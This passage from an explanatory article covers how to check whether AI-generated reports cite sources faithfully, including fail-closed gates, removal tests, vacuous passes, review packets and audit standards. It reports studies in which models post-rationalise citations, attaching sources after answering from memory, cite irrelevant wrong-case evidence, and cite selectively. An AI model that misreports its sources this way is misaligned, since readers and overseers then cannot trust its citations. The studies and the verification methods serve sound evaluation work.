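Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search showed no detectable improvement over the original model. Search-R1's rate of following the planted words changed by between −1.2 and +4.3 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and ReSearch's by between −1.6 and +0.8. None of these changes was statistically significant. R-Search did slightly worse, following the planted words more often than the original model on all four datasets, but only the 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The study had an 80%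 chance of detecting a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a small improvement.

The likely reason is that none of the rewards depended on whether the citation was right. Khan and Bhuyan suggest planting words during training and penalising the model when its citation follows them. In their test, the agents could not search, because every model had to receive the same five passages. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own sources.

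### What a moved citation means

Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia datasets, but they also offer another explanation. Once the words are in the passage, it does contain part of the claim. The model was instructed to answer only from the passages, so it may have cited that passage because it was following instructions. They have not checked a sample by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

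The Joker example doesn't fit the rival reading very well. The altered summary never mentions the film, and its fragment "Heath Ledger plays the" breaks off before naming a role, so a careful reader couldn't affirm the claim from it. But the rival reading may be right for other cases, where four words contain the whole answer. If so, the figures overstate the rate of post-rationalisation among the moved citations.

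The rate could also underestimate the share of citations that are post-rationalised. If a model answered from memory, then looked for the best match and chose the Heath Ledger article both times, the test would count its citation as unaffected. The safest conclusion is that four stray words can redirect a noticeable share of this model's citations.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer an explanation based on the internal state of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it short factual questions, each with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, and copied parts of its internal state from one run into the other to find which parts affect whether it starts a citation. In one example, the document reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asks for Uganda's capital. Whether the model cited the document depended in large part on detecting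 that "Uganda" appeared in both. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

The model may therefore produce citations and answers through partly separate processes, which would explain why planted words can change which source it cites without changing its answer. The experiment covered one small model and very simple questions, so larger models may behave differently.

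### Memory as a backup

A removal test can also miss a source that the model used. Suppose the writer model takes the figures from s1 but would have recalled them from memory if s1 had been missing. The sentence still appears when s1 is removed, so s1 scores close to zero even though the figures came from it.

Changing the source is often more informative than removing it. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if altering the relevant information changes either the statement or how the model reaches it. If a tester edits the figures in s1 so that falls drop from 50 to 46, a model that uses s1 should report a drop of 8%. If it still writes 18%, the figure came from memory or from a copy that the tester missed.

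However, the edit makes the source conflict with the model's memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) points out that such tests conflate where an answer came from with how the model resolves conflicts. A model might follow s1 when s1 contradicts its memory and still rely on memory when the two agree.

Brink and colleagues avoided conflicts by building examples in which the model had only one place to get the answer. Either the model could produce a name from memory and software had removed it from the passage, or the passage contained a name that the model had failed to produce in earlier tests. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to use the model's internal state to distinguish the two cases. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes reached F1 scores of up to 0.96. Classifiers given only the passage text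 scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains part of this result but not most of it.

Probes need access to the model's internals, which outside auditors of a commercial system rarely have. The probes' training examples also differ from an auditor's hardest case, where the answer is in both the source and the model's memory. In that case, nobody has a reliable label for which one the model used.

### Does reliance matter if the reader can check?

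A reader who opens the trial report, finds s1 and s2 and does the subtraction has all the evidence needed to support the claim about falls. Whether falls dropped by 18% doesn't depend on how the writer model arrived at the sentence. People often write something they already know and look up a reference afterwards, and readers don't reject the reference for that reason.

On this view, a good support check is enough, and it would even catch the Joker citation, because a reader who applied the "according to" test would reject the cited passage. Khan and Bhuyan argue that a reader who opens the passage will be reassured to find the claim's wording there, but that describes a hurried reader.

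Wallat and colleagues reply that readers can't always check citations themselves. In law and medicine, the documents may be long and technical, and a reader may depend on the model to have read them properly. A citation then serves partly as an assurance that the model used the document, which is false if the model answered from memory.

A model that post-rationalises can also select evidence unfairly. Suppose two of the five trials in the pool found fewer falls and three found no change. A model that has learned that prevention programmes work could write "Trials have found that these programmes reduce falls" and cite the two that agree. Both links would pass a support check. A model that had worked from all five trials would be more likely to report the disagreement. But searching the pool for contradicting segments is a more direct remedy, and it works whether or not the model relied on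 its sources.

Whether a model relied on the source it cites matters more when sources change. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives the example of a compliance assistant that cites paragraph 7 of a document for a regulatory decision. If the regulator amends paragraph 7, an assistant that answers from memory may give the old decision and cite the new text. Under the paper's rule, the citation is valid only if removing paragraph 7 changes the decision. The concern is reasonable, but the rule is too strict when another paragraph is enough to support the same decision.

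Whether the model used the source it cites also matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the system's next report. A model could score well on famous trials because it remembers them, and those scores would be weak evidence of how well it would report a trial published last week. Brink and colleagues found that answering from the wrong source, such as from memory when the answer was in the context, raised error rates by up to 70%. Using the right source didn't guarantee a correct answer, so testing whether the model used a source can't replace checking whether the source supports the claim.

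A reader who has checked that a source supports a single claim doesn't need to know whether the model used that source. Testing for use is worthwhile when the question is about the system, and a sample of claims is usually enough. Suppose an auditor changes one figure in the sources behind each of 20 claims, along with any copies of that figure, and has the model write the report again. If the new figure appears in 14 of the claims, the model used the sources for those 14, at least when they disagreed with its memory. For the other 6, the auditor should look for missed copies before concluding that the model relied on memory. The auditor should also rerun the report with the original sources to see how many figures change by chance.

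## Making software reject a claim whose evidence is missing

An auditor can test only a sample of claims, but the software that publishes a report handles every claim and can withhold those whose evidence is missing. It can check that each link exists, that its saved source opens, and that the quotation and hashes still match. These checks don't require any judgment about meaning, which remains the validator's job.

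### A gate that fails closed

Software that *fails closed* withholds a claim unless every check succeeds, while software that fails open publishes the claim unless a check finds a problem. The results differ when a check can't run. If the saved copy of the trial report won't open, a program that fails open can't compare the quotation with the source, so it finds no mismatch and publishes the claim about falls. A program that fails closed marks the claim "unresolved" and withholds it.

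The part of the software that makes this decision is called a gate. In the pseudocode below, `group` lists the links that together are enough to support the claim. For the falls claim, these are the links to s1 and s2.

```
gate(claim, group, links, validator):
    if group is empty:
        return UNRESOLVED, "no links listed"
    for each id in group:
        link = links.find(id)
        if link does not exist:
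            return UNRESOLVED, "link missing"
        if link has an empty field:
            return UNRESOLVED, "field missing"
        if hash(claim.text) != link.claim_hash:
            return UNRESOLVED, "claim changed"
        source = open_saved_copy(link.address)
        if source did not open:
            return UNRESOLVED, "source unavailable"
        if hash(source) != link.source_hash:
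            return UNRESOLVED, "source changed"
        if text_at(source, link.location) != link.quotation:
            return UNRESOLVED, "quotation mismatch"
        add the quotation and its neighbouring sentences to passages
    verdict = validator(claim, passages)
    if verdict == "supported":
        return PASSED
    if verdict == "refuted" or verdict == "not enough information":
        return REJECTED, verdict
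    return UNRESOLVED, "unreadable verdict"
```

The gate can return PASSED in only one place, after all other checks. It returns UNRESOLVED if a field is empty or contains an error message instead of a verdict. The publishing program should include a claim only if the gate returns exactly PASSED, so a crash or timeout also keeps the claim out. REJECTED means the validator read the evidence and did not find support, while UNRESOLVED means the check never reached a usable verdict.

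If a claim has redundant support, the software can run the gate on each group separately and publish the claim if one group passes.

### Deleting a link to test the gate

Developers can test the gate automatically by deleting one link at a time and checking that it withholds the claim:

```
removal_test(claim, group, links):
    always_yes = a validator that answers "supported" to everything
    expect gate(claim, group, links, always_yes) is PASSED
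    for each id in group:
        damaged = copy of links without id
        expect gate(claim, group, damaged, always_yes)
               is UNRESOLVED, "link missing"
```

The stand-in validator approves everything, so any refusal must come from the program's own checks. The first `expect` line runs the gate on undamaged links, because a gate that refused every claim would otherwise pass the test. The last line checks both the result and the reason for it, so a gate that refuses the claim for a reason other than the missing link fails the test.

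This test works because the group still lists the deleted link. If someone also removes s1 from the group, the gate treats the group as complete with only s2, and the stand-in approves the claim. Only a real validator can detect that the patients' ages alone don't support a claim about falls. The automated test therefore complements the removal test on the validator. It makes no model calls, so developers can run it after every change to the software.

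### Following one number through Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, applies a similar gate to the numbers in a chatbot's answers. The chatbot retrieves a record, which Solatorio calls a "claim", from a database. The record contains an identifier, an indicator such as GDP growth, an entity such as a country, a date, a reference value v*, a unit and some metadata. The chatbot has to put each number it writes inside a tag with the record's identifier, and a program compares that number with v*.

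Let v be the displayed number, converted to the record's unit. A policy, set in advance, allows one or more of these comparisons:

- Exact: v = v*
- Rounded to d decimal places: round(v) = round(v*)
- Alias: v × s = v*, where s is an approved scale, such as 1,000 for "thousand"
- Tolerance: v differs from v* by no more than a set margin, and the text includes a word such as "about"

The acceptance rule marks a number as verified if at least one allowed comparison succeeds.

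In Solatorio's example, a user asks for the Philippines' GDP growth in 2024. The database returns 5.69201612823412 with the identifier 0328, and the model writes 5.69%. The policy requires an exact match, so the comparison fails and the reader sees a warning. If the policy had allowed rounding to two decimal places, the number would have passed, because both values round to 5.69. If the model had written 5.69% without a tag, the number would have had no verification mark under any policy.

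Under the paper's fail-closed theorem, a number stays unverified if it has no valid tag, if its tag refers to a record that doesn't exist, or if the comparison fails. The proof is short because "unverified" is the default and only a successful comparison changes it. The proof assumes nothing about how the model behaves. The program that displays the answer adds the "verified" mark, so the model can't create one by writing the word in its text.

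PCN marks only verified numbers. It leaves unverified numbers in the answer, either unmarked or with a warning, so a reader has to notice when a mark is missing.

The rule also checks very little besides the number. If the model attributed the 5.69% to Vietnam but used the tag for record 0328, the number would still pass. The comparison can also accept a wrong number, because it rounds the displayed number as well as the reference value. With rounding to whole numbers, a displayed 6.4 would match a reference value of 5.7, since both round to 6. Comparing the unrounded displayed number with the rounded reference value would prevent this.

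PCN doesn't yet cover calculated values, so it could not verify the 18% in the falls claim from records of 50 and 41. Solatorio proposes extending it so that the program repeats the calculation. The method also depends on models adding the tags, and the paper gives no figures for how often they do.

Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, requires a formal proof for calculations. A language model looks up values in a table with software tools, then writes a proof of its answer. The proof checker Lean accepts the proof only if it rests on values that the tools returned, and otherwise the system abstains. When Ren supplied correct formal versions of 120 claims, the system answered all 120 correctly, while the same model and tools without proofs answered 114 correctly. When a model translated the claims into formal versions itself, it made errors in 1.7% or 3.3% of cases,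 depending on the model. Lean can't catch those errors, because a proof of a mistranslated claim can still be valid.

### Dividing the work between rules and models

Most claims also contain words that a numerical comparison cannot check. Systems differ in how much of the checking they assign to a program rather than a model.

*From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (Kim, 2026) fixes the facts before the model writes anything. The reports forecast next month's default rate for a South Korean scheme that repays tenants' deposits when landlords default. For each report, a program fills in an "evidence contract" with eight fields: the forecast, the recent baseline, the direction of change, the main drivers, the important periods, similar past cases, high-risk past cases and caveats. The model may put these fields into words but may not add facts. In one case, the forecast was 23.71%, which was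 9.21 percentage points below the baseline of 32.92%. The difference was larger than the 3-point threshold, so the program set the direction to "Down".

After the model writes the report, rules check its direction, numbers, units and periods against the contract. A program can't simply match statements about causes, policy or the market to a field, so the system uses a model to help find unsupported ones. A failed check alerts an analyst instead of blocking the report, and the analyst accepts, revises or rejects the text.

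Eight models each wrote full reports on 24 synthetic cases, with three ways of presenting the evidence. These are the shares of reports that passed each check:

| Check | Raw data | With the contract | With the contract and a fixed outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the main driver | 90.6% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Mentions the important period | 21.9% | 62.0% | 90.6% |
| Keeps the exact values behind the direction | 70.8% | 87.5% | 100% |
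| Handles the high-risk case correctly | 77.1% | 86.5% | 91.7% |

The contract improved results on every check, but about 9% of the reports written with the outline left out the important period, so the later checks are still needed. A report can pass all of them and still mislead a hurried reader. In the example, "down" was correct, but the average loan-to-value ratio was still 87%, which Kim treats as a reason to keep the case under review.

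*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that grades AI agents' work against a list of criteria. One criterion, for example, is that the stored savings goal for a house is $20,000. A model searches for evidence and proposes facts, each with an evidence type and a source location. A program rejects any fact whose location is incomplete or whose source it can't retrieve. The program can check by itself whether a stored value equals $20,000, whether the agent used a particular tool, which of two events came first, and whether a file exists.

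Facts that need interpretation go to a separate model call, which receives only the proposed fact and the cited text. If the program can't read the reply, it rejects the fact. When the search budget runs out, any undecided criterion becomes "unmet", with a marker showing that evidence is missing. Without that marker, a reader couldn't tell an agent's failure from an unfinished search.

Sanayei and colleagues also switched off parts of the system to see what each contributed. F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.93 when they removed all checking of proposed facts, and it fell by the same amount when they removed only the separate model call. Having that model check exact facts, instead of the program, made no difference. On this material, the gain came from the checks that required judgment. Exact facts were fairly rare in the test, so mechanical checks might help more on a map full of figures and quotations.

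In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the program's rules come after the judge. A language model returns a verdict, along with its view of each passage and how much of the claim the evidence covers. If the verdict breaks any of four rules, the program changes it to "not enough information". The table shows what the rules did to the verdicts of a 9B model on 293 claims, most of which came with all the evidence that annotators had marked:

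| Rule | Requirement | Verdicts changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | At least one passage must agree with the verdict, with confidence of 0.6 or more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | The evidence must cover what a "supported" claim asserts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | The verdict must be "conflicting evidence" if, and only if, passages disagree | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
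| Attribution | For claims with words such as "said", a second model call must confirm who said what, and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The rules turned 10 right verdicts into wrong ones and corrected 5. Most of the harm was in AVeriTeC's real-world claims, where correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65 out of 100. The attribution rule caused most of the harm. It was the only rule that used a second model call, which a crude keyword search triggered. For example, the claim "35% of revenue goes to states. (In Nigeria)" was reviewed because the search matched "states" as a reporting verb.

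The other three rules compare fields that the judge has filled in, so their results depend on how the judge fills them in. In two cases, two passages together supported a claim, and the judge marked each as partial support. Neither passage alone satisfied the stance rule, so the program discarded a correct verdict. The falls claim would fail in the same way. A gate for an evidence map should therefore apply such a rule to each group of segments as a whole.

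In five other cases, the judge concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but its verdict field read "supported". The stance rule detected the contradiction but could only withhold the verdict. Correcting the verdict to match the judge's views of the passages would have given the right label in all five cases, but in only 19 of 27 similar cases in a wider test with ten judges. Running the judge again is therefore safer.

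The wider test left out the attribution rule. The effect of the other three ranged from a gain of 4 correct verdicts for one judge to a loss of 15 for another. Anyone who adds such rules should measure them with the judge they will use.

### Unresolved and malformed records

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, tested whether a program handles missing evidence as its specification requires. Their audit looks for AI search answers that don't disclose a source's relationship with the subject, such as a product recommendation based on a paid affiliate's review. For each source, it records whether there is a relevant relationship with the subject, whether the AI's answer adopted the source's claim, whether the relationship affects how a reader should interpret that claim, and whether the answer disclosed the relationship.

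Each of the four questions can be answered yes, no or unknown, which gives 81 combinations. Only "yes, yes, yes, no" counts as an omission. The 65 combinations with at least one unknown are unresolved, and the other 15 are not omissions.

The researchers then removed evidence by changing one known answer at a time to "unknown". Each of the 216 possible changes led to "unresolved". They also damaged each of the 16 complete records in 12 ways, for example by deleting a required field or altering a quotation. The program rejected all 192 damaged records as malformed. Separating the two outcomes is useful because an unresolved record needs more evidence, while a malformed one needs a technical repair.

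Zhou and colleagues stress that these results show that the program conforms to its specification and don't measure its accuracy on real text. They generated the records artificially and supplied the four answers, so the program never had to interpret a web page. The specification classifies any record with an unknown answer as unresolved, so only a programming error could have changed the 216 results. If a person had wrongly answered that a relationship was unimportant, the record would still have passed every structural test. The researchers have not yet compared the audit's findings with independent human judgments.

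Their specification is also stricter than logic requires. If a source has no relationship with the subject, there is nothing to disclose, so the answer to the fourth question can't change the result. A program that used such shortcuts would resolve 66 of the 81 combinations instead of 16. Zhou and colleagues chose the stricter rule so that every resolved record contains all four answers, but they don't claim it is always better. A publisher has a similar choice when the link to the press release breaks and the links to s1 and s2 still work. Withholding the falls claim would keep the map complete, even though the claim has enough support without the press release.

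### Checks that pass because they examined nothing

In many programming languages, a test that every item in a list meets a condition succeeds when the list is empty. A gate that checked only whether every link had a matching quotation would therefore pass a claim with no links. This is a *vacuous pass*, in which a test succeeds because it has nothing to check. The pseudocode above avoids it by rejecting an empty group before the loop begins.

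Engineers who verify hardware and software have studied this problem for decades. They use a model checker, a program that tests whether a design satisfies a stated property. *LASA* (2025) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of any system that never receives a request. To detect such a vacuous pass, an engineer can replace "grant" with something impossible and run the model checker again. The new property can hold only if there are no requests, so if it passes, the original result provided no evidence that the system grants requests. A removal test uses similar reasoning.

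Vacuous passes are common. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an earlier finding that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design, and that these passes always point to a real problem.

Other vacuous results are harmless. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, note that users find some of them meaningless. One example in Sauron's instructions is a rule that negative numbers must appear in parentheses. A document without negative numbers satisfies the rule, and the system has to cite a search that found none. An evidence map can handle empty lists similarly. The software should record how many items each check examined, and its developers should decide in advance where zero is acceptable. A report may have no direct quotations, but if the software finds no claims in a 20-page report,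 something has probably gone wrong.

Model checkers can detect vacuous passes mostly automatically, but *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that no equivalent tool exists for the hand-written gates in AI agent software. Developers can instead use mutation testing, in which they deliberately break a program in a small way and rerun its tests. If every test still passes, the tests don't check the broken part.

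For the gate above, a developer would delete one refusal at a time. The removal test would fail if the developer deleted the check for a missing link, but it would still pass without the check on the source's hash, because every record in the test has a correct hash. Hill (2026) found in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* that 75 of the 112 rejection statements in an evidence checker could be deleted without making any test fail.

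The remedy is to write at least one test for each refusal. Each test uses a record with a single fault and checks that the gate gives the expected reason. Some faults trigger more than one check. If a tester changes a word in the saved trial report to test the quotation check, the file's hash changes too, and the gate returns "source changed" before it reaches the quotation. The tester must therefore store the new hash before running the test. Zhou and colleagues also stored new hashes for their damaged records, except where the hash or the record's identity was the fault under test.

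## Review packets and audits

Software can withhold the falls claim when a link breaks, but a person has to decide whether s1 and s2 support it and whether the wording is fair. That person needs a *review packet*, a bundle containing the report's claims, their linked segments, the validator's verdicts, the test results and anything still unresolved. A good packet lets a reviewer judge each claim without having to search for the source or accept a test result on trust.

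### One completed entry

The entry for the falls claim might look like this after the press release (s3) is added to the evidence pool. The details are fictional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | c12: "Falls dropped by 18% among patients over 75." |
| Linked segments | s1: "Falls went from 50 to 41 per 1,000 patient-days." s2: "All participants were over 75." The claim needs both. |
| Calculation | (50 − 41) ÷ 50 = 18% |
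| Surrounding text | Before s1: "The hospitals counted falls from incident reports." After s1: "No ward closed during the trial." Before s2: "Hospitals enrolled patients on admission." |
| Source version | Trial report, version 2, copy saved on 3 March 2026; s1 on page 6, s2 on page 3; all hashes match |
| Support check | Supported with s1 and s2, in three runs out of three |
| Removing one linked segment | Without s1: not enough information. Without s2: not enough information |
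| Removing segments from the pool | Without s1 and s2: supported. Without s1, s2 and s3: not enough information |
| Control removal | Without s4: supported |
| Other support | s3, the press release, which takes its figure from the trial report and so is not independent |
| Contradicting evidence | None in the pool |
| Unresolved | s1 gives a rate, but "falls dropped" could mean the number of falls |
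| Decision | Revise to "The rate of falls dropped by 18% among patients over 75". A. Moreno, 9 March 2026 |

Without the row on other support, a reviewer could easily take it as a sign of bad links that the verdict stayed the same after s1 and s2 were removed. The control in this entry is rather weak because it removed one segment, while the largest removal took out three. A real pool would normally have enough text for a control of the same size.

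A sentence revised after review is a new claim with a new hash, so the software should withhold it until the validator has checked the new wording and someone has repeated the source removals.

### What to read first

An entry like this takes a few minutes to read properly, and the invented report has 200 claims that passed the support check. The removal results are a reasonable way to decide which ones a person reads first:

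| Order | Claims | Removal results | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | The validator approves the claim whatever the evidence, even with names masked | Judges the claim from the sources, ignoring the verdict |
| 2 | 12 | A control removal changed the verdict | Reads the segments and reruns the tests |
| 3 | 9 | The validator had used its memory, but the links passed once the tester masked the names | Reads the segments |
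| 4 | 35 | Other text in the pool supports the claim | Checks where the other text came from and records each group |
| 5 | 141 | Clean pass | Reads a random sample |

The table omits claims that the software rejected or left unresolved. Those claims are already out of the report, and someone has to repair or delete them. A refuted claim deserves attention before anything in the table, because the same mistake may appear elsewhere in the text.

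The last group is the least suspicious, but it may contain the most bad links. If one in ten is bad, as in the earlier sample of 50, about 9 bad links remain among the 91 unread claims, while the first group has only three claims in total. The reading order should therefore also depend on how a claim will be used. If a hospital will spend money based on the 18% figure, someone should read that entry first, even though its links passed every test.

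In practice, review software can give low priority to pages that are worth reviewing. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, describes software that screened 56,198 web pages from German health insurers. It produced 35,998 records of passages that might need checking and sent 21,452 of them to a queue for case-by-case review. Möller then had a model re-examine 300 pages that the software had given low priority, and it flagged something worth reviewing on 100 of them. That rate can't be applied to the other 37,683 low-priority pages, because the sample deliberately favoured risky pages and no person checked the results. It is still a good reason to keep sampling low-priority pages.

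The queue also depends on which model builds it. Two models that assessed the same 182 flagged cases agreed on 75.8% of them. Möller describes the output as a workload rather than a list of errors, and a reviewer should read removal results the same way, because a claim near the top of the list may be sound.

### How well people check

A final human reviewer helps only if that person catches mistakes. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) compared how well people and software found errors in tables from a simulated cancer trial. Each set of tables contained 15 planted errors, such as a percentage that didn't match its count. Seven biostatisticians each checked one set for at least 15 minutes and were encouraged to continue for up to 45 more. They could write their own programs but could not use AI.

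The software, in which a language model interprets the table labels and ordinary code checks the numbers, found 99.3% of the planted errors. The biostatisticians found fewer, and their results varied more. They tended to miss errors they could find only by recalculating a figure or comparing several tables, and they often flagged a plausible number close to the altered one. The comparison favours the software, because the researchers planted only the kinds of error it had rules for and the time limit was short for this work. Still, it makes sense to let a program do the arithmetic and show the result, as in the calculation row above, so that the reviewer can spend more time on wording and context.

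Lu and colleagues' software reports each problem with the value it found, the value it expected, the rule it applied and the location in the table. A reviewer can then tell an arithmetic error from a disagreement about how to read the trial's plan. Removal results likewise need to include the segments that the tester removed and the resulting verdict, because "failed removal test" is of little use without them.

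In the two trials of biomedical links described earlier, links from claims to sentences helped readers check faster, but readers caught more contradictions only when the links also marked contradicting sentences. The packet therefore always has a row for contradicting evidence, even if the entry is "none".

The validator's verdict can also influence the reviewer. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors agreed with GPT-4o much more often when they saw its grade first. Software that displays the packet could therefore show the claim and its segments, ask for the reviewer's own verdict, and only then reveal the validator's verdict and the test results. This conflicts slightly with using those results to order the queue, because a reviewer will guess that the first few claims are doubtful. Mixing in some claims that passed cleanly would make the order less revealing.

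### Reports that cite evidence from the wrong case

In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested how much citations can be trusted when the evidence is unrelated to the case. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. It always received the passage and the same instructions, including one to cite an item of evidence only if it directly supported a finding, while Yoo varied the rest of the evidence.

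In one version, the model writing the report received notes on the passage and selected quotations from it. In another, it received readings from interpretability tools, which try to describe what happens inside an AI model. These readings came from a second model as it processed the same passage. In a third, Yoo replaced the readings with ones in the same format from a different case, without telling the model writing the report.

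Reports cited an average of 3.87 items with the notes and quotations, 10.13 with the readings from the right case, and 9.65 with the readings from the wrong case. The model therefore cited irrelevant evidence almost as much as relevant evidence. It cited about 96% of the available readings from one tool when they came from the wrong case, and 93% when they came from the right one. The labels that this tool attaches to patterns inside the model are short, readable, and easy to quote.

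Human reviewers then scored the reports from 1 to 5 against answers that people had written from the passages alone. In the wrong-case version, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence, where a higher score means worse misuse. Most of the reports were therefore largely right about the policy but cited evidence that belonged to another policy. Only 3 of the 39 warned that any of their evidence was weak.

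The model had the policy passage throughout, so it could reach correct findings from it and attach the irrelevant readings afterwards. A reviewer who checked only the findings would have passed those reports. Removing the readings would probably have left the findings unchanged, which would show that the readings contributed nothing, but not that they came from the wrong case.

Even readings from the right case had mixed effects. Reports that used them scored about as high for correctness as reports based on notes and quotations (4.60 against 4.68) but were much less closely tied to the passage (3.25 against 4.52). When the model received everything together, usefulness rose from 4.68 to 4.92, but misuse also rose in all 60 cases. A packet can therefore contain too much evidence. These results come from one small model, and current models may be better at ignoring irrelevant material.

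The same trick would also test reviewers. A manager could put segments from another report into a few entries, keep a private list of them, and count how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers approve most of the planted entries, their approval of the real ones is weak evidence that those are correct. The manager must remove the planted entries before publication.

### What auditors have to write down

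Financial auditors have long had to make their work checkable by people who weren't involved in it. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of public companies. Its *AS 1215* requires records that enable "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The records must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. An amended version of the standard, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, leaves this rule unchanged.

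The international standard, ISA 230, has nearly the same rule. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes a UK version, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), which defines an experienced auditor as someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of the client's industry. The records therefore only have to make sense to someone with that background. For the falls report, the equivalent reader might be a nurse or statistician who knows what a patient-day is but has never seen the report.

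One way to test a review packet is to give an entry to someone who did not run the original check and ask them to repeat the removal test. They will need the exact text of the claim, the version of the pool, the segments removed, the validator's instructions, and the name and version of the model. They may still get a different answer, because models vary between runs and companies withdraw old versions, so the packet should also contain the validator's original replies. Writing only "Accurate" beside a footnote would not be enough, because nobody could tell what the checker had compared.

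Under AS 1215, the audit file must also include any information about significant issues that contradicts the auditor's final conclusions, along with what the auditors did about it. It must record disagreements within the team and how they were settled. A review packet should likewise include conflicting test results. If the validator approved the falls claim in two runs and rejected it in a third, the entry should include all three. The UK standard allows auditors to leave out superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking, but that exception wouldn't cover a rejection of the claim's final wording.

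Auditors must also identify the items they tested. AS 1215 gives the example of a sample that starts with invoice 452 and takes every 40th invoice after it. The reviewer who reads 50 of the 141 clean passes should likewise record how the software chose them, so that someone outside the review can draw the same 50 and confirm that nobody avoided the difficult ones.

Under both standards, a spoken explanation is not enough by itself, though auditors can use one to clarify a written record. According to FRC guidance, records written after the work are likely to be less accurate than records made at the time. Similarly, a model's explanation of its citations is likely to be less accurate if the model writes it after finishing the report.

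The comparison with audits is limited because audit documentation standards cover the record of the work, while other standards cover whether the evidence was good enough. An audit can therefore be well documented but badly judged. The UK standard also says it is neither necessary nor practicable for auditors to document every matter they consider. Similarly, a packet can reasonably give a full entry to a claim that affects a decision and a shorter one to background facts.

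### Sourcing rules for intelligence reports

US intelligence reports, like AI-generated ones, combine many sources of uneven quality into a few judgments. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2015, sets the rules for their citations. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or "a specific aspect of analysis" depends on one.

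The directive bars analysts from using these endnotes for sources that add background but don't support any particular judgment. Those sources may go in a separate, optional list. In the falls report, s1 and s2 would need endnotes, while s4, the sentence about six hospitals, could appear only in the optional list. Many AI-generated reports would be easier to check if they followed this rule, since a reader can't tell from a footnote number whether the source is evidence or further reading.

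Endnotes should cite the most original source suitable for the analysis, so an analyst would cite the trial report rather than the press release. If a reader who opened the source wouldn't see why it matters, the text has to explain its relevance. The directive mentions sources whose relevance is clear only in combination with another source, and s2 is one of these. A reader who followed a footnote from a sentence about falls to "All participants were over 75" might well think the citation was a mistake.

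Analysts also describe the quality of each source where it affects a judgment, including the source's access to the facts, its possible bias and the age of its information. The directive strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the main judgments, and where they agree or conflict. This summary would make a good first page for a review packet. For the falls report, it might state that every figure comes from one trial and that the press release is not a second source.

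If a source may change or disappear, such as a web page or a phone call, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. AS 1215 requires auditors to keep their files for seven years. The right period for keeping an AI-generated report's sources depends on how long people will act on the report. According to Federal News Network, a further standard from December 2024 covers citations of public and commercial data, including services that use AI.

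### Trails with an extra step

Audit files and endnotes both lead back to the original document, but some AI systems put their own notes between a claim and its source. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) presents a model that reviews scientific papers. As it reads, the model keeps a log of the paper's claims and its own questions and observations, and it updates these entries when it finds new evidence. The software rejects any strength or weakness in the final review that doesn't cite entries in the log.

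Two people checked 120 points from reviews of 30 papers. They asked whether the cited log entries supported each point, and whether each of the 172 cited entries matched the paper:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The log supports the point | 98.3% of points |
| The log entry matches the paper | 87.2% of entries |
| The point passes both checks | 84.2% of points |

Comparing the reviews only with the log would have found 2 bad points out of 120. Tracing the points back to the paper raised the total to 19. The model had made most of these errors while reading the paper and taking notes, and the review then repeated them.

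The model made two main kinds of error. Sometimes it took a number from the wrong row or column of a table, and 60% of these mistakes involved tables with merged or layered headings. Other times it recorded a result correctly but added an explanation that the paper never gave. Errors were more common in entries the model had revised several times.

A removal test on the log would miss nearly all of these errors. If the log wrongly recorded that falls went from 50 to 46, a validator would approve the claim of an 8% drop with that entry and reject it without the entry, so the link would pass even though the figure was wrong. The packet therefore has to contain the source's own words, and any removal test should use those words instead of a model's notes.

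The log can also contain things that the final text leaves out. In another test, Fang and colleagues gave the model 115 papers from an existing collection, each with one planted logical error. The model's reviews identified 27% of the errors, and its log noted some of the others. A reviewer who only follows links from the finished text back to the notes will miss those entries, so it helps to list the notes that no claim cites, especially any that raise a doubt.

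### Wrong claims and missing records

A claim can fail an audit because it is wrong or because nobody kept the evidence. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited their own system, XCIENTIST, and three other systems that carry out AI research automatically, and counted the two kinds of failure separately.

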